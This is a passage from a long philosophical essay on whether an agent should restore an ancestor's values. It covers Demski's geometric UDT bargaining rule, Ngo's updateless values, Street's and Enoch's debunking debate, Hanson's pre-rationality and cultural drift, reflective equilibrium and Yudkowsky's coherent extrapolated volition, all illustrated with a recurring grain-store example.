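| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice, whereas ordinary UDT would pay all five times and an updating agent would never pay. This result assumes that both parties would have nothing if they failed to agree. If each could keep its $500 without an agreement, the party that sees tails would lose money on every payment and would refuse them all. Demski recognised that the party that benefits in Omega's game has nothing to offer the other, and he imagined the payments as part of some larger bargain.

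*Geometric UDT* (2025) turns the idea into a definite rule, using the example of a machine built to serve human values. The machine assigns a probability of one half to humans valuing rainbows and one half to their valuing puppies, and it will be able to tell which within three seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, filling it with puppies, which are harder to make, is worth 90 if humans value puppies, and anything else is worth 0. UDT handles this case well, because making whatever humans turn out to value has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, while making rainbows regardless has an expected value of only 50.

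The trouble comes from values that Demski calls nosy neighbours, which also apply to worlds where humans value something else. If both sets of values apply equally to both worlds, making rainbows in both is worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100, while making whatever humans value is still worth 95. A UDT machine will therefore make rainbows even after it discovers that humans value puppies.

Demski's rule starts by dividing the prior into hypotheses, which in this case are the two guesses about human values. The fallback is whatever an updating agent would do. The machine then chooses the policy π that maximises the product, over every hypothesis h, of

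Eₕ(U | π) − Eₕ(U | fallback)

where Eₕ is the average utility according to h. Each term is what that hypothesis gains from the bargain. In the nosy version, the fallback gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90. Rainbows everywhere would give them 200 and 0, so the puppy hypothesis would lose 90 and the rule excludes that policy. Suppose the machine could also make some rainbows in the puppy world and some puppies in the rainbow world, wherever they were easy to produce. If one such plan gave the two hypotheses 130 and 110, the product of their gains would be 30 × 20 = 600. If another gave them 160 and 95, it would be 60 × 5 = 300. The rule picks the first plan, although the second has a higher average.

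A commenter noticed that if a policy made both hypotheses worse off, the product of their losses would be positive, so the rule has to exclude losses explicitly. The rule also fails if two hypotheses have exactly opposite preferences. Neither can gain unless the other loses, so the best product is zero, and the rule ranks a policy that benefits all the other hypotheses no higher than one that benefits none. Demski accepted this and suggested that the bargain might cover only a large enough coalition of hypotheses.

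Another commenter thought the machine should make rainbows, because they take fewer resources and neither set of values depends on which world the machine is in. Demski agreed that this would be right if people really wanted half of each. But he meant the probabilities to describe uncertainty about what people want. If they turned out to love puppies, a universe of rainbows would be a catastrophe that the machine could have avoided.

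Ordinary UDT would also recommend the bargaining policy if it started from some other prior, one that is fair to the hypotheses rather than an honest estimate of how likely they are. As with Alice's new prior, the agent's earlier selves may never have held it.

### Going back to earlier preferences

All these proposals revise the agent's starting beliefs, but none addresses whether it should go back to an earlier self's preferences. The AI researcher Richard Ngo found this suspicious. He was considering a version of UDT in which an agent returns to its earlier beliefs, briefly looks for the policy that best serves its present utility function, and then carries it out. Ngo asked how the agent is supposed to know what it cares about if it goes back so far that it doesn't know who or where it is.

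He first tried withholding the present utility function from the earlier self. The earlier self could choose a policy for all the utility functions it might later have, but it would need to combine them, and there is no standard way to do that. Next he let the earlier self also choose how its later values would be derived from its experience, but decided that this didn't work. He gave no reason, but an earlier self with that much freedom might choose values that are easy to satisfy, much as the hedonistic agent takes the drug. He concluded that the agent has to go back to an earlier set of preferences too, including preferences about how its values should develop. The earlier self uses these to choose both the policy and the later values.

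The earlier self might therefore tell the agent to change what it wants. Ngo admitted this sounded wacky, but asked whether it was any weirder than telling the agent to change its policy, since the agent's values came from some process anyway. He thought this brought UDT closer to an ethical theory. He didn't propose it as a useful version of UDT, and working through it made him doubt the whole idea of going back to an earlier agent and letting it make commitments.

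In the grain store case, the result depends on whether the early self wanted its concern to narrow. If it narrowed its concern on purpose, its preferences about how its values should develop support leaving them narrow. If its concern faded against its wishes, it would tell its successor to return to the earlier values, and Ngo's version of UDT would make the successor do so.

One reply was that UDT needs no change, because an agent can treat its true utility function as another unknown to learn about. Ngo answered that nobody can observe a utility function, so the agent would still need a rule for inferring one from experience. The other participant also worried that such an agent would give everything away to the versions of itself whose wants were easiest to satisfy.

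Ngo didn't think this was always a mistake. He imagined two worlds, one where lollipops are easy to make and paperclips hard, and one where the reverse is true. In the lollipop world, a lollipop maximiser tells a paperclip maximiser that it had committed to hand over all its resources in the paperclip world if the paperclip maximiser would do the same in this one. If each can make 100 of whatever is easy or 10 of whatever is hard, and the two worlds are equally likely, the paperclip maximiser can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55 paperclips without the deal and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 200 = 100 with it. Under UDT, it therefore hands over its resources. But Ngo thought it would be nuts to give everything to a pain maximiser just because pain happened to be easier to make than pleasure, and he offered no rule for telling such cases apart.

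Another participant recalled that UDT was developed on the assumption that an agent's preferences never change. On this view, going back to an earlier state of belief is a way of preserving the preferences that came with it, and a current utility function that differs from them is a bug. Ngo thought it misleading to speak as if agents had their utility functions from the beginning. If an agent's values have changed, calling the new ones a bug doesn't settle which values it should follow, because that assumes the ancestor's values are its real ones.

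Ngo later compared a commitment to a part of the mind that still influences decisions but no longer learns. He suggested, provocatively, that trauma is how evolution implements UDT. Someone whose society traumatised them into conformity as a child may still obey it as an adult, when they have other options. This mechanism can be useful, since a person who gets very angry when mistreated is harder to mistreat. But he thought that both trauma and UDT commitments do harm because they form before the person could have found anything better.

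### From revising beliefs to revising values

Wei Dai's example of the narrowing agent showed that ordinary UDT gives no reason to return to earlier values. Treating values the way Macé and colleagues treat beliefs would even give the agent a reason to keep its current ones. An open-minded agent asks what it should have believed at the start, judged by its present standards. If it asks the same question about values, it will conclude that it should have valued what it values now, and it will choose Keep. To choose Restore, it must correct the ancestor's beliefs by present standards but leave the ancestor's values unchanged, and it needs some other reason for treating the two differently.

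Demski remarks in a reply about *Geometric UDT* that UDT blurs the line between beliefs and values, because its probabilities can seem to measure how much an agent cares about each possibility. If an agent stops caring about a counterpart only because the coin landed the other way, returning to an old prior might restore the concern. But the two owners of the grain store agree that the outsiders exist and are hungry, and no change in the present self's probabilities would make it care about feeding them.

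Ngo's version also raises the question of how far back to go again, because a lineage has had many sets of preferences as well as many states of belief. He mentioned that Christiano had once briefly suggested going back until the agent is mostly ignorant of its own values. At that point no particular ancestor stands out, and the agent would have to weigh all the values it might have ended up with.

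### The bargaining rule in the grain store

Demski designed his rule for rival guesses about one set of values, but it can also be tried on two selves that each know their own values. The fallback is Keep, because the present self chooses this when acting on its own values and information.

| Option | Ancestor's gain | Present self's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore | 10 | −10 | −100 |
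| Compromise | 7 | −3 | −21 |
| Keep | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keep wins and the ancestor gets nothing, because this rule, like ParetoUD, never lets either party do worse than the fallback.

The ancestor can do better if the bargain covers other ways its history could have gone. Suppose that, before the lineage settled among one people, there was an even chance that its concern would narrow. The owner of the store would choose Keep if it narrowed, and otherwise would still have the ancestor's values and choose Restore. Without a bargain, each set of values has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If the owner chose Compromise in both cases, each would get 7. Both gain 2, the product of the gains is 4, and the rule selects Compromise. If narrowing had been 90 per cent likely, the present self's values would have had an expected payoff of 9 without a bargain. Compromising every time would reduce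 that to 7, so the present self would accept only a smaller concession, such as compromising in an occasional harvest.

This works only if the present self is a nosy neighbour, meaning that it cares who would have eaten in a history where its concern never narrowed. It must also decide as though it didn't know which history it was in. If it cares only about the grain that actually exists, choosing Compromise gives up 3 and gains nothing. Suppose instead that another branch of the lineage had kept the ancestor's values, owned a store of its own, and offered to favour the present self's people in return for a share of the present self's store. The present self could accept this as an ordinary trade, without going back to any earlier viewpoint.

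## Whether the history of a morality can discredit it: arguments from 2006 to 2026

The owner of the grain store might distrust its morality because of where it came from. It cares mostly about one people because it lived among them, and it would presumably have favoured another people if it had settled elsewhere. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, meaning an argument that a belief or value loses its justification because of how it arose. If such an argument discredits the present self's morality, does it also give the present self a reason to return to the ancestor's?

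### Street's dilemma

The philosopher Street (2006) made a debunking argument against realism about value in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. Realists hold that some things are good, bad, right or wrong independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. Antirealists can also say that someone is wrong about what he ought to do, but they think the standard that makes him wrong ultimately comes from his own attitudes.

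Street's first premise is that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. People almost everywhere think they have reason to do what helps them survive, to return favours, and to do more for their own children than for strangers. These are the judgements one would expect if natural selection had shaped them. A creature that saw kinship as a reason to harm someone, for example, would attack its offspring and leave few descendants.

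Street argues that natural selection acted on tendencies simpler than moral judgements, such as a chimpanzee's sense that help calls for help in return, and that those tendencies influenced the judgements people later made. She doesn't claim that people inherit the judgements themselves, which depend heavily on culture and upbringing. If we had evolved to be more like lions, males might often feel that the situation called for killing another male's young, and our considered morality would probably look very different. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and that her conclusion depends on them being roughly right.

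Realists then have to explain how this influence is related to the moral truths they believe in. Suppose there is no relation, so that natural selection pushed our ancestors towards whatever helped them reproduce, and any match with the moral truth was luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides set the course. Some boats will drift there, but nobody who travels this way should expect to. A realist who accepts this should conclude that most of our moral judgements are probably false.

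Street answers the objection that people have corrected their values through thousands of years of reflection. She points out that we can assess one evaluative judgement only by relying on others. If most of the judgements we started with were wrong, the ones we used to correct them were mostly wrong too.

A realist might instead say that natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks there is a better one. On her account, the judgement that you should return a favour links a situation to a useful response, rather like the reflex that pulls your hand away from a hot surface. Ancestors who thought they should look after their children left more descendants because they looked after them, whether or not they were right to think so. This explanation doesn't rely on moral truths. The realist's does, so realists also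 have to explain how recognising moral truths helped anyone survive, since missing one isn't dangerous in the way that missing a predator is.

The realist's hypothesis is particularly weak at explaining tendencies that people now reject. Humans readily think that outsiders deserve less than members of their own group. Natural selection can explain this, since people who favoured their own group would mostly have helped relatives and others likely to help them in return. If the tendency is a moral mistake, our ancestors can't have acquired it by perceiving a moral truth.

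Street concludes that we should give up realism. If what is valuable depends on what creatures value, it is no surprise that the values natural selection gave us overlap with what is valuable. On her view, there was no value before there was life, and creatures began to value things because those that did tended to survive.

### A realist reply

In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010), the philosopher David Enoch tries to explain why our moral beliefs overlap with independent moral truths. He calls his explanation a pre-established harmony. Two clocks can show the same time, although neither affects the other, because someone set them both correctly. Enoch needs something that could connect moral truths with our beliefs in a similar way. He starts by assuming that survival or reproductive success is "at least somewhat good", as quoted in *Can Moral Realists Deflect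 Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*. Natural selection pushed our ancestors towards judgements that promoted survival. If survival is good, many of those judgements were roughly right, even though their accuracy had no effect on who survived.

Natural selection would have led us to think survival good whether or not it was, so Enoch's assumption that survival is good is one of the judgements in doubt. A realist can answer that we can't show any of our faculties to be reliable without assuming something, since we check even our eyesight partly by looking. That seems a fair defence of realism's consistency with evolution, but it won't reassure someone who has already lost confidence that survival is good.

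Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma if a certain normative claim is true, and the other side if it is false. Either way, the dilemma would add nothing to the worries realists already had about moral knowledge.

Realists can also resist Street by pointing to something that seems bad whatever anyone thinks of it, such as pain. Her reply depends on what they mean by pain. If it is a sensation that a creature might not mind, then a patient who enjoys the sensation because of a drug has no obvious reason to stop it. If a sensation counts as pain only when the creature dislikes it, then its badness depends partly on the creature's attitude. On the second definition, a hungry outsider's pain is still bad for the outsider, but that doesn't settle how much the owner of the grain store should care about it.

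Enoch's reply doesn't settle this either. Both owners of the store agree that survival is good. If everyone's survival is equally good, that favours the ancestor, but if each agent has more reason to protect its own people's survival, that favours the present self. Each could defend its own morality with its own version of Enoch's assumption.

### The ancestor's values have a history too

Suppose the present self accepts that living among one people would have narrowed its concern whether or not narrower concern was right. That doesn't show that the ancestor was right, because the ancestor's equal concern also had causes. Perhaps the ancestor grew up on a trade route, where people who treated strangers well prospered.

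In an example with invented numbers, the present self starts out thinking it equally likely that everyone matters equally and that its own people matter more. Living among one people had a 90 per cent chance of narrowing its concern, whichever view is correct, so the narrowing is not evidence for either view. If life on the trade route had a 90 per cent chance of producing equal concern, again whichever view is correct, the ancestor's opinion is not evidence either. The odds stay even, so the present self has lost a reason to trust its own view without gaining a reason to trust the ancestor's.

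To favour the ancestor, the agent needs the further premise that the process that formed the ancestor's view was more sensitive to moral truth than the one that formed its own. Suppose the trade route that shaped the ancestor's view had a 60 per cent chance of producing a belief in equal concern if that belief is correct, but only a 20 per cent chance if it isn't. If the agent starts with even odds, the ancestor's opinion makes equal concern three times as likely as the alternative, or 75 per cent likely.

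Some histories might support such a premise. The ancestor may have known more about how strangers lived, or the present self's concern may have narrowed because a ruler lied to it about them. Even then, the present self should treat the ancestor's view as evidence and weigh it with everything else it knows. Discovering the lies would also give the present self a reason to reconsider without consulting the ancestor's view, since it could ask what it would think of the strangers if it knew the truth.

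A more general argument might start from Street's own explanation of why people favour their group. Natural selection explains that tendency more easily than it explains concern for distant people who will never return a favour. Perhaps people reasoned their way to that concern, which would make it more trustworthy. But a belief that natural selection didn't produce may have other causes just as unrelated to the truth, such as trade, religion or imitating a parent. Street thinks her dilemma applies to any influence extensive enough to make most of our values doubtful, if moral truths aren't part of the best explanation of its effects. She doesn't exempt reasoning, because it starts from values we already have.

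This argument would also support equal concern whichever self held it. In the reversed example, the ancestor cared only about its own people and the successor cares about everyone, so by this argument the successor should ignore the ancestor. Going further back would not escape doubtful influences, because earlier stages have histories of their own. The creatures at the start of a human lineage had tendencies that owed even more to natural selection and even less to reflection.

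If Street is right to reject realism, the ancestor gains no authority from that. She considers a view on which each community's own attitudes fix what it means by "good". Two communities that disagree about whether something is good may then mean different things by the word, and neither can accuse the other of a mistake. The same could be true of the two owners of the store. An antirealist can still say that the present self is mistaken by its own standards, for instance if its view wouldn't survive in reflective equilibrium, but the view's history alone can't show this.

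### Correcting beliefs that came from an accident

Natural selection influenced everyone, but some influences differ by chance from one agent to another. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Robin Hanson (2006) asked whether a rational agent could keep a belief that it acquired through such an influence. If someone was sure that fleas sing, and then learned that she believed this only because an experimenter had altered her brain, she would probably think it irrational to go on believing it. Hanson argued that something similar holds for an agent's prior.

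An agent starts with its prior, so it has no earlier beliefs with which to assess it. Hanson therefore imagined a "pre-agent" that doesn't yet know which prior it will receive. Let q be the pre-agent's probabilities and p the prior it might receive. For any event E, he required that

q(E | p) = p(E)

The agent should believe what the pre-agent would believe after learning the prior that nature had assigned to the agent. In the full version, the pre-agent learns everyone's priors. Hanson called an agent that meets this condition pre-rational.

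Suppose two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite, and attribute this to their different priors. To be pre-rational, each must think that his own prior would have favoured a smaller universe only in circumstances where a smaller universe was more likely. He must also think that, given his own prior, the other astronomer's prior is no further evidence about the universe's size. But if their priors differ because one inherited a gene for optimism and the other didn't, the size of the universe didn't affect who got the gene, and the same rules of inheritance applied to both. If they agree about this, they can't both rationally keep their different priors. Hanson thought that relying on attitudes typical of the whole species might still be acceptable, but this wouldn't justify differences between its members.

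Wei Dai replied with a simpler case, which *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses. A programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will think that coins have a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of landing heads. The robot is about to see another coin tossed. To be pre-rational, it would need

q(heads | first prior) = 2/3 and q(heads | second prior) = 1/3

But the programmer's toss has no effect on the other coin, so the two probabilities should be the same. Whatever the robot thinks about its origins, it can't satisfy Hanson's condition while it accepts that the tosses are unrelated.

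The condition doesn't determine what the robot should believe instead. Wei Dai suggested that the two robots the programmer might have built could coordinate without communicating. Each could infer that if it moved to a probability of 1/2, the other would too, because 1/2 is the midpoint between their probabilities. Hanson answered the general complaint by saying he was proposing one constraint on rationality, and that nobody should expect a full method for becoming rational from any starting point. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* finds the robot's position intuitively wrong even though it breaks no law of probability. It compares the correction to repairing a robot's memory after a cosmic ray altered it.

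*Hansonian Pre-Rationality* describes an AI whose drunk programmer set its optimism somewhere between −100, where it expects constant disaster, and +100, where it expects heaven. The essay takes Hanson to mean that an agent that learns its beliefs had an irrational source should come to agree with the other versions of itself that might have existed. That seems right when the versions are on an equal footing, but they may not be. In an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a careful programmer wins an AI construction kit in a lottery. If a superstitious woman had won instead, her AI would have believed that her lottery tickets were unusually lucky. The careful programmer's AI needn't adjust its beliefs toward that AI's. Hanson agreed that such an AI wouldn't count as pre-rational by his definition, and said his main target was the claim that sane people can reasonably start from different priors.

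An agent should therefore correct a belief that came from an unrelated accident unless it has an independent reason to think the accident left it better informed. The owner of the grain store needed the same kind of reason to prefer the ancestor's moral judgement to its own.

### Correcting values that came from an accident

Wei Dai asked whether an agent that should treat its prior as something it learned about itself should treat its utility function the same way. But a pre-agent with its own values wouldn't change what it ultimately wanted just because it learned which utility function it was about to receive. If every version of the agent had to keep the pre-agent's values, every version would want the same things. Wei Dai thought this might show that something was wrong with pre-rationality, unless someone could explain why it should apply only to beliefs.

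Hanson argued that beliefs are about the world, so they shouldn't change when only the believer has changed. Values are about the agent, so he saw nothing irrational in their changing when the agent does. He knew that many combinations of probabilities and utilities lead to the same choices, and he used this distinction to decide what belongs in each. Wei Dai suggested that the line between the objective and subjective parts of preference might fall somewhere else, but he had only a vague idea of where. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* also describes the distinction as fuzzy. Still, it suggests that two people who learn that they disagree only because of genetic chance might reasonably average their beliefs, but it does not endorse averaging their values.

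Suppose a coin toss decided whether the early self in the grain store example settled beside a river or in the hills. The river people think bad floods come every ten years, and the hill people think they come every thirty. When the successor by the river learns about the toss, it has reason to doubt its estimate and look for better records. The toss also decided which people it would love, but no record could show that love to be inaccurate. A mother doesn't usually love her children less when she realises that she would have had and loved other children with a different husband.

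The successor loves the river people and may think they matter more than the hill people from everyone's point of view. If so, it would have believed the opposite had the coin landed the other way. The two versions of itself can't both be right, and if neither had better evidence, it should give up the claim. But if it claims only that the river people matter more *to it*, the two versions don't contradict each other. It can therefore give up the first claim and still choose Keep.

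Giving up the stronger claim would leave the successor thinking that the two peoples matter equally. This matches the ancestor's view only because the toss was between two opposite kinds of favouritism. If the toss had been between staying impartial and coming to favour the river people, the midpoint would be a mild favouritism that neither self held. The correction moves the agent towards the views it might have had, and gives no special weight to an ancestor's view.

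### Yudkowsky on evolution's luck

Someone who defends our present values by observing how well they turned out is using those same values to judge the result. In *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow* (2008), the AI researcher Yudkowsky asked how a process as mindless and cruel as natural selection could have produced creatures capable of love. He called this a "moral miracle", but later explained that it wasn't really one, because we rely on human values when we call the path that led to them fortunate.

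Hanson asked him whether the universe had therefore been terribly lucky to produce values like ours. One reader answered that our particular values may have been unlikely, but our approval of them wasn't, because a species approves of the values it has evolved. A species descended from Street's imagined lions might be equally grateful for the history that led it to kill its rivals' young.

Yudkowsky was explaining why the result looks fortunate to us, and his explanation is no more circular than saying that people brought up on a cuisine tend to be glad they were. It would be viciously circular as an argument that human values are correct, because if almost any species would approve of its own values, our approval of ours is no evidence that they are better than the alternatives. Everyone who judges evolution has to use some values to do it, as Street said about reflection in general.

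Enoch's reply to Street goes further. He also begins with something we value, the survival that natural selection promoted, but he uses it to argue that our moral beliefs are fairly reliable. Yudkowsky's position doesn't depend on that conclusion. He holds that natural selection's indifference to love is no reason for us to stop caring about it.

The ancestor can defend equal concern in the same way. But looking back doesn't always lead to approval. As another reader noticed, many people would like to be rid of the human tendency to unite by hating outsiders, even though it evolved just as love did.

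### How Hanson thinks cultures go wrong

By the 2020s, Hanson was much more worried about changing values than he had been in 2010, when he accepted that our descendants' values would differ from ours. His theory of cultural drift is perhaps the fullest recent argument that the morality of rich modern societies is a mistake. He explained it in the essay *Beware Cultural Drift* and in a long interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*).

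Hanson thinks humans owe their success mainly to cultural evolution, in which people copy each other's habits and groups with better habits do better. Cultures often adopted harmful habits, but this used to matter less. A few centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of cultures, because each small peasant community could develop its own habits. Most were close to starvation, and disease and invasion were common, so a community with many harmful habits was likely to lose out to its neighbours.

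Since then, trade, travel and shared media have merged small cultures into a few very large ones. Hanson thinks much of what passes for multiculturalism is variety in food, clothes and holidays, with little tolerance for real differences over family, religion or the roles of men and women. The large cultures are rich and seldom fight wars, so a bad habit can last a long time without destroying them. Values have also been changing faster. Factions fight over what people should think about work, family or death, and the winners present the result as progress.

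Hanson distinguishes three ways a culture can change. It may follow a program that natural selection favoured long ago, such as a tendency to behave differently when food is plentiful. It may change because selection removes the groups that did worse. He calls everything else drift. Drift isn't always harmful, and he admits he has little confidence about whether any single change is good or bad. But he expects the combined effect of a thousand unchecked changes to be bad, as random changes to working software usually are.

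An invented calculation shows why the number of cultures matters. Suppose each culture changes ten habits in a generation, and each change has a 40 per cent chance of helping by one point and a 60 per cent chance of harming by one point. The average culture loses two points. Among 1,000 villages, however, one or two on average will make at least nine helpful changes and gain eight points or more. If those villages expand and the others copy them, the whole region improves. With only five large cultures, there is a 40 per cent chance that none of them improves. If cultures are also rich enough to survive their mistakes, the ones that get worse remain.

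Hanson turned to companies as smaller examples that would be easier to study. In his account, most industrial innovation comes from better firms replacing worse ones, while the culture inside a firm tends to decay. Managers can hire, fire and give orders, and they stand to make a lot of money if they reverse the decay, but they usually fail. The interviewer, Jim Rutt, had twice been brought in to turn a company around, once replacing 100 of the 110 staff. He guessed that such attempts succeed about a third of the time. The leaders of a civilisation have less power over its culture and less to gain from improving it, so Hanson expects them to do even worse.

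### Fertility and the remedies

Hanson's standard example of harmful drift is falling fertility. In many rich countries women now have too few children to replace the population, and people often highly value the habits that contribute to this, such as long education and late marriage. Suppose one culture averages 1.5 children per woman, where 2.1 would keep its numbers steady. After three generations it will be about 36 per cent of its original size. A group that averages five children, as some strict religious communities have done, will be more than 13 times its original size. If the second group started with 1 per cent of the population, it would end with about 27 per cent, provided its children kept its ways and nobody else joined either group.

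A culture can also grow by attracting other people's children, but in *On Evolved Values*, Hanson argues that such growth may not last. If you make purple more popular but, in doing so, reduce the share of people with the habits that led you to promote it, purple will eventually decline too. He applies the same reasoning to good deeds: someone who builds a useful bridge and has fewer descendants as a result helps people now but leaves fewer people disposed to build bridges later.

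He predicts that evolution will eventually produce descendants, biological or artificial, who know that what they value is having more descendants, because a creature that pursues this goal directly can adapt to more situations than one with our jumble of desires. The only way he sees to prevent this is to stop evolution or slow it drastically. A strong government covering the whole civilisation might manage that, but he fears that the civilisation would slowly rot. He doesn't think stopping evolution would be worth that, even though his theory of what went wrong favours our ancestors' values.

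Hanson's account of drift suggests less drastic remedies. People could test changes to deep values before adopting them, much as companies test new products. They could also try to keep more cultures that differ in important ways, so that selection can act on those differences. Hanson has long advocated futarchy, a system in which voters choose a measure of success and betting markets pick the policies most likely to raise it. If voters were willing, they could choose the long-term survival of their culture as the measure.

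None of these remedies requires a culture to bring back its ancestors' values. Those values helped people survive in villages without contraception, modern medicine or mass schooling, but they may not help people now. In the grain store example, Hanson's standard might even favour the present self. A lineage that shared everything with strangers in every famine might have died out, while one that fed its own people first survived. If so, the narrowing of concern was an adaptation, and restoring equal concern would be a mistake.

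### Is failing to spread a moral mistake?

Hanson grants that people may not care about winning the evolutionary contest and may be content to pursue their current values, but he says they must then accept that people like them will become a smaller share of the future. This is a serious warning to anyone who wants their values to last. But someone who values art, equality or quiet could reply that a future full of people devoted to having descendants wouldn't preserve those values either. Such a person has no reason to adopt the more successful values, though she may have a reason to raise children who share her own.

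Hanson has also defended what he calls a neo-Social Darwinism, which recommends studying how best to take part in the struggle between competing values and ways of life. One reader objected that a policy's losing to its rivals in the long run is a reason against adopting it only if adopting it makes the world worse. An economist could oppose price controls even if they were popular enough to spread everywhere. Hanson answered that people can make this sort of objection to any definite claim about moral value, including the claim that we should seek the greatest good for the greatest number. He is right that the objection doesn't single out his view. But a utilitarian can at least point out that suffering matters to whoever suffers, and Hanson would need to say something comparable about having a shrinking share of the population.

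Another reader offered the missing argument. Cultures with false beliefs about physics lost out to those with true ones, so perhaps success is also evidence that a culture's morality is correct. This is the tracking hypothesis that Street criticised, applied to cultures. If it were true, moralities that had survived harsh selection would deserve more trust than recent ones, and this could be the extra premise that favours an ancestor's preferences. But Hanson says invasion was one of the pressures that disciplined the old cultures. A village that conquered its neighbours and took their land might have spread its values very effectively, and it is hard to see why this would make those values more likely to be true.

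The evidence that modern culture is maladaptive is also narrow. Fertility is one measure, and a fall in it need not come from a change in values. People who want what their grandparents wanted may have fewer children because housing costs more or because they expect every child to survive. One of Hanson's readers blamed economic inequality, which makes parents anxious about securing their children a place in the middle class. Hanson's distinction also allows that humans may have an old program for having fewer children in some conditions, in which case the decline wouldn't be drift. The analogy with companies is suggestive, but firms compete for customers and close when they run out of money, and Hanson warns that very large cultures may behave differently.

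He has since tried to loosen people's attachment to their values by telling them that they are not their values, since they existed before acquiring them. He asks them to consider that the cultural process that produced those values is badly broken. A reader replied that "broken" is itself a value judgement. Learning that the process failed gives people a reason to look for repairs only if it failed by a standard they care about, such as having grandchildren or keeping their civilisation alive.

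## Whether present values can show themselves mistaken: reflection and its limits

An agent can judge its values only by using some of them, but it can still find them mistaken. Its values may depend on false beliefs or conflict with each other. It may also find that it acquired some of them through influences that, by its own standards, it should have rejected. The owner of the grain store could discover any of these faults without asking what its ancestor thought.

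### Mistakes an agent can find by its own standards

Factual mistakes are the easiest to recognise. Carlsmith imagines a man who wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot that aliens built, and it has no feelings. If the man knew this, he would stop caring about it in this way. Similarly, the owner of the grain store might keep the grain at home because it believes that outsiders have plenty. If it learns that they are starving and opens the store, its deepest values may not have changed. The original example stipulates that the owner isn't making this kind of mistake, but a real agent has to check whether its beliefs are true.

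Another of Carlsmith's characters, Giovanni, has three beliefs that can't all be true. He thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit. He thinks it is permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child. He also thinks there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. Logic alone is enough for him to see that at least one belief is false, but not which one. He would in fact give up the third belief and keep buying suits, whereas giving up the second would require him to become much more generous.

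Carlsmith also describes a woman who feels passionately about a cause without realising that she took it up to impress a friend. If she knew, she would reject the feeling. A debunking argument depends on whether the process behind a value was sensitive to moral truth, but she only needs to ask whether she approves of the process. The owner might learn that its indifference to outsiders began when it laughed at its neighbours' jokes about them to fit in, and be ashamed. Or it might think that living closely with people is exactly how anyone should learn whom to care about, and keep its values. Even shame wouldn't settle what to do next, because an agent can want to be rid of an attitude it picked up from jokes without wanting to care about everyone equally.

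### Reflective equilibrium in the grain store

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls called the goal of this kind of self-examination reflective equilibrium. A person reaches it when she has adjusted her general principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. She may drop a principle because it forbids something that seems plainly fine, or drop a judgement because it fits no principle she can accept.

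Suppose the owner starts with the principle that a people should feed itself first, but also believes the hill people did wrong when they followed that principle and turned the owner's grandparents away during a drought. The owner could resolve the conflict by revising the principle so that a people may put itself first only when it has nothing to spare. The hill people had full barns, so turning the grandparents away was wrong under the revised principle.

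Then the owner thinks about how it divides grain among its own families. It gives nothing extra to the well-connected ones, because it believes nobody should go hungry because of their birth. But outsiders didn't choose where they were born. The owner looks for a relevant difference and recalls that its own people built the store. But their infants built nothing and still get a share, while some of the builders came from the next valley and get none. If the owner can't find a difference it is willing to apply consistently, it has to give up either its rule about birth or its preference for its own people. It is surer of the rule, so it chooses Restore.

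In a second version, the owner starts with the same principle but different judgements. It thinks the hill people were within their rights, and that its grandparents would have done the same. It divides grain equally among its own families because they promised to share each other's losses, and it has made no such promise to anyone else. It thinks a mother who cared no more for her own children than for strangers would be failing them. On reflection, it accepts that other peoples may put it last. It might decide to give away grain that would otherwise rot, but it still chooses Keep. This owner has made no error of fact or logic, and its principles fit its judgements at least as well as the first owner's do.

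The first owner comes to agree with its ancestor without deferring to it, though its rule about birth may be inherited from that ancestor. A lineage can narrow its concern but still apply some of the reasons for the wider concern where they cause no trouble, such as in dividing grain at home. Reflection can then recover a view that the present self had dropped. If the change removed those reasons too, reflection has nothing from which to recover the view. Franklin-Hall would say that such an agent has lost its old values rather than revised them, but the agent may be unable to tell, because it can't notice the absence of a reason it no longer understands.

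It is also unclear how much weight the owner should give a simple principle when it conflicts with a strong feeling about a case. Scientists have some reason to prefer simple theories if simple theories have often turned out to be true. Carlsmith asks why someone who denies that there are independent moral truths should also prefer simplicity in ethics. A first owner that trusted its affections more and its principles less might have given up the rule about birth. "Reflective equilibrium" therefore covers many procedures, which can lead to different conclusions.

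### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to turn this kind of reflection into a goal for a very powerful AI. He began with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

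The full proposal covers all of humanity. The machine would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would act where those extrapolated wishes agreed. The clause about the people we wish we were is meant for cases like Fred's plan to murder Steve. Fred says Steve must be stopped from hurting others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves it out of Fred's volition.

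Yudkowsky objected to giving a machine the best moral principles its programmers knew, because morality had improved greatly over a few thousand years and nobody knew how far it still had to go. Black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus within living memory. A few years from now, people might be as horrified by something that seems normal today as we are by segregation, and a machine with fixed principles would make that mistake permanent. He pointed out that the people who proposed such principles never included a way of correcting them.

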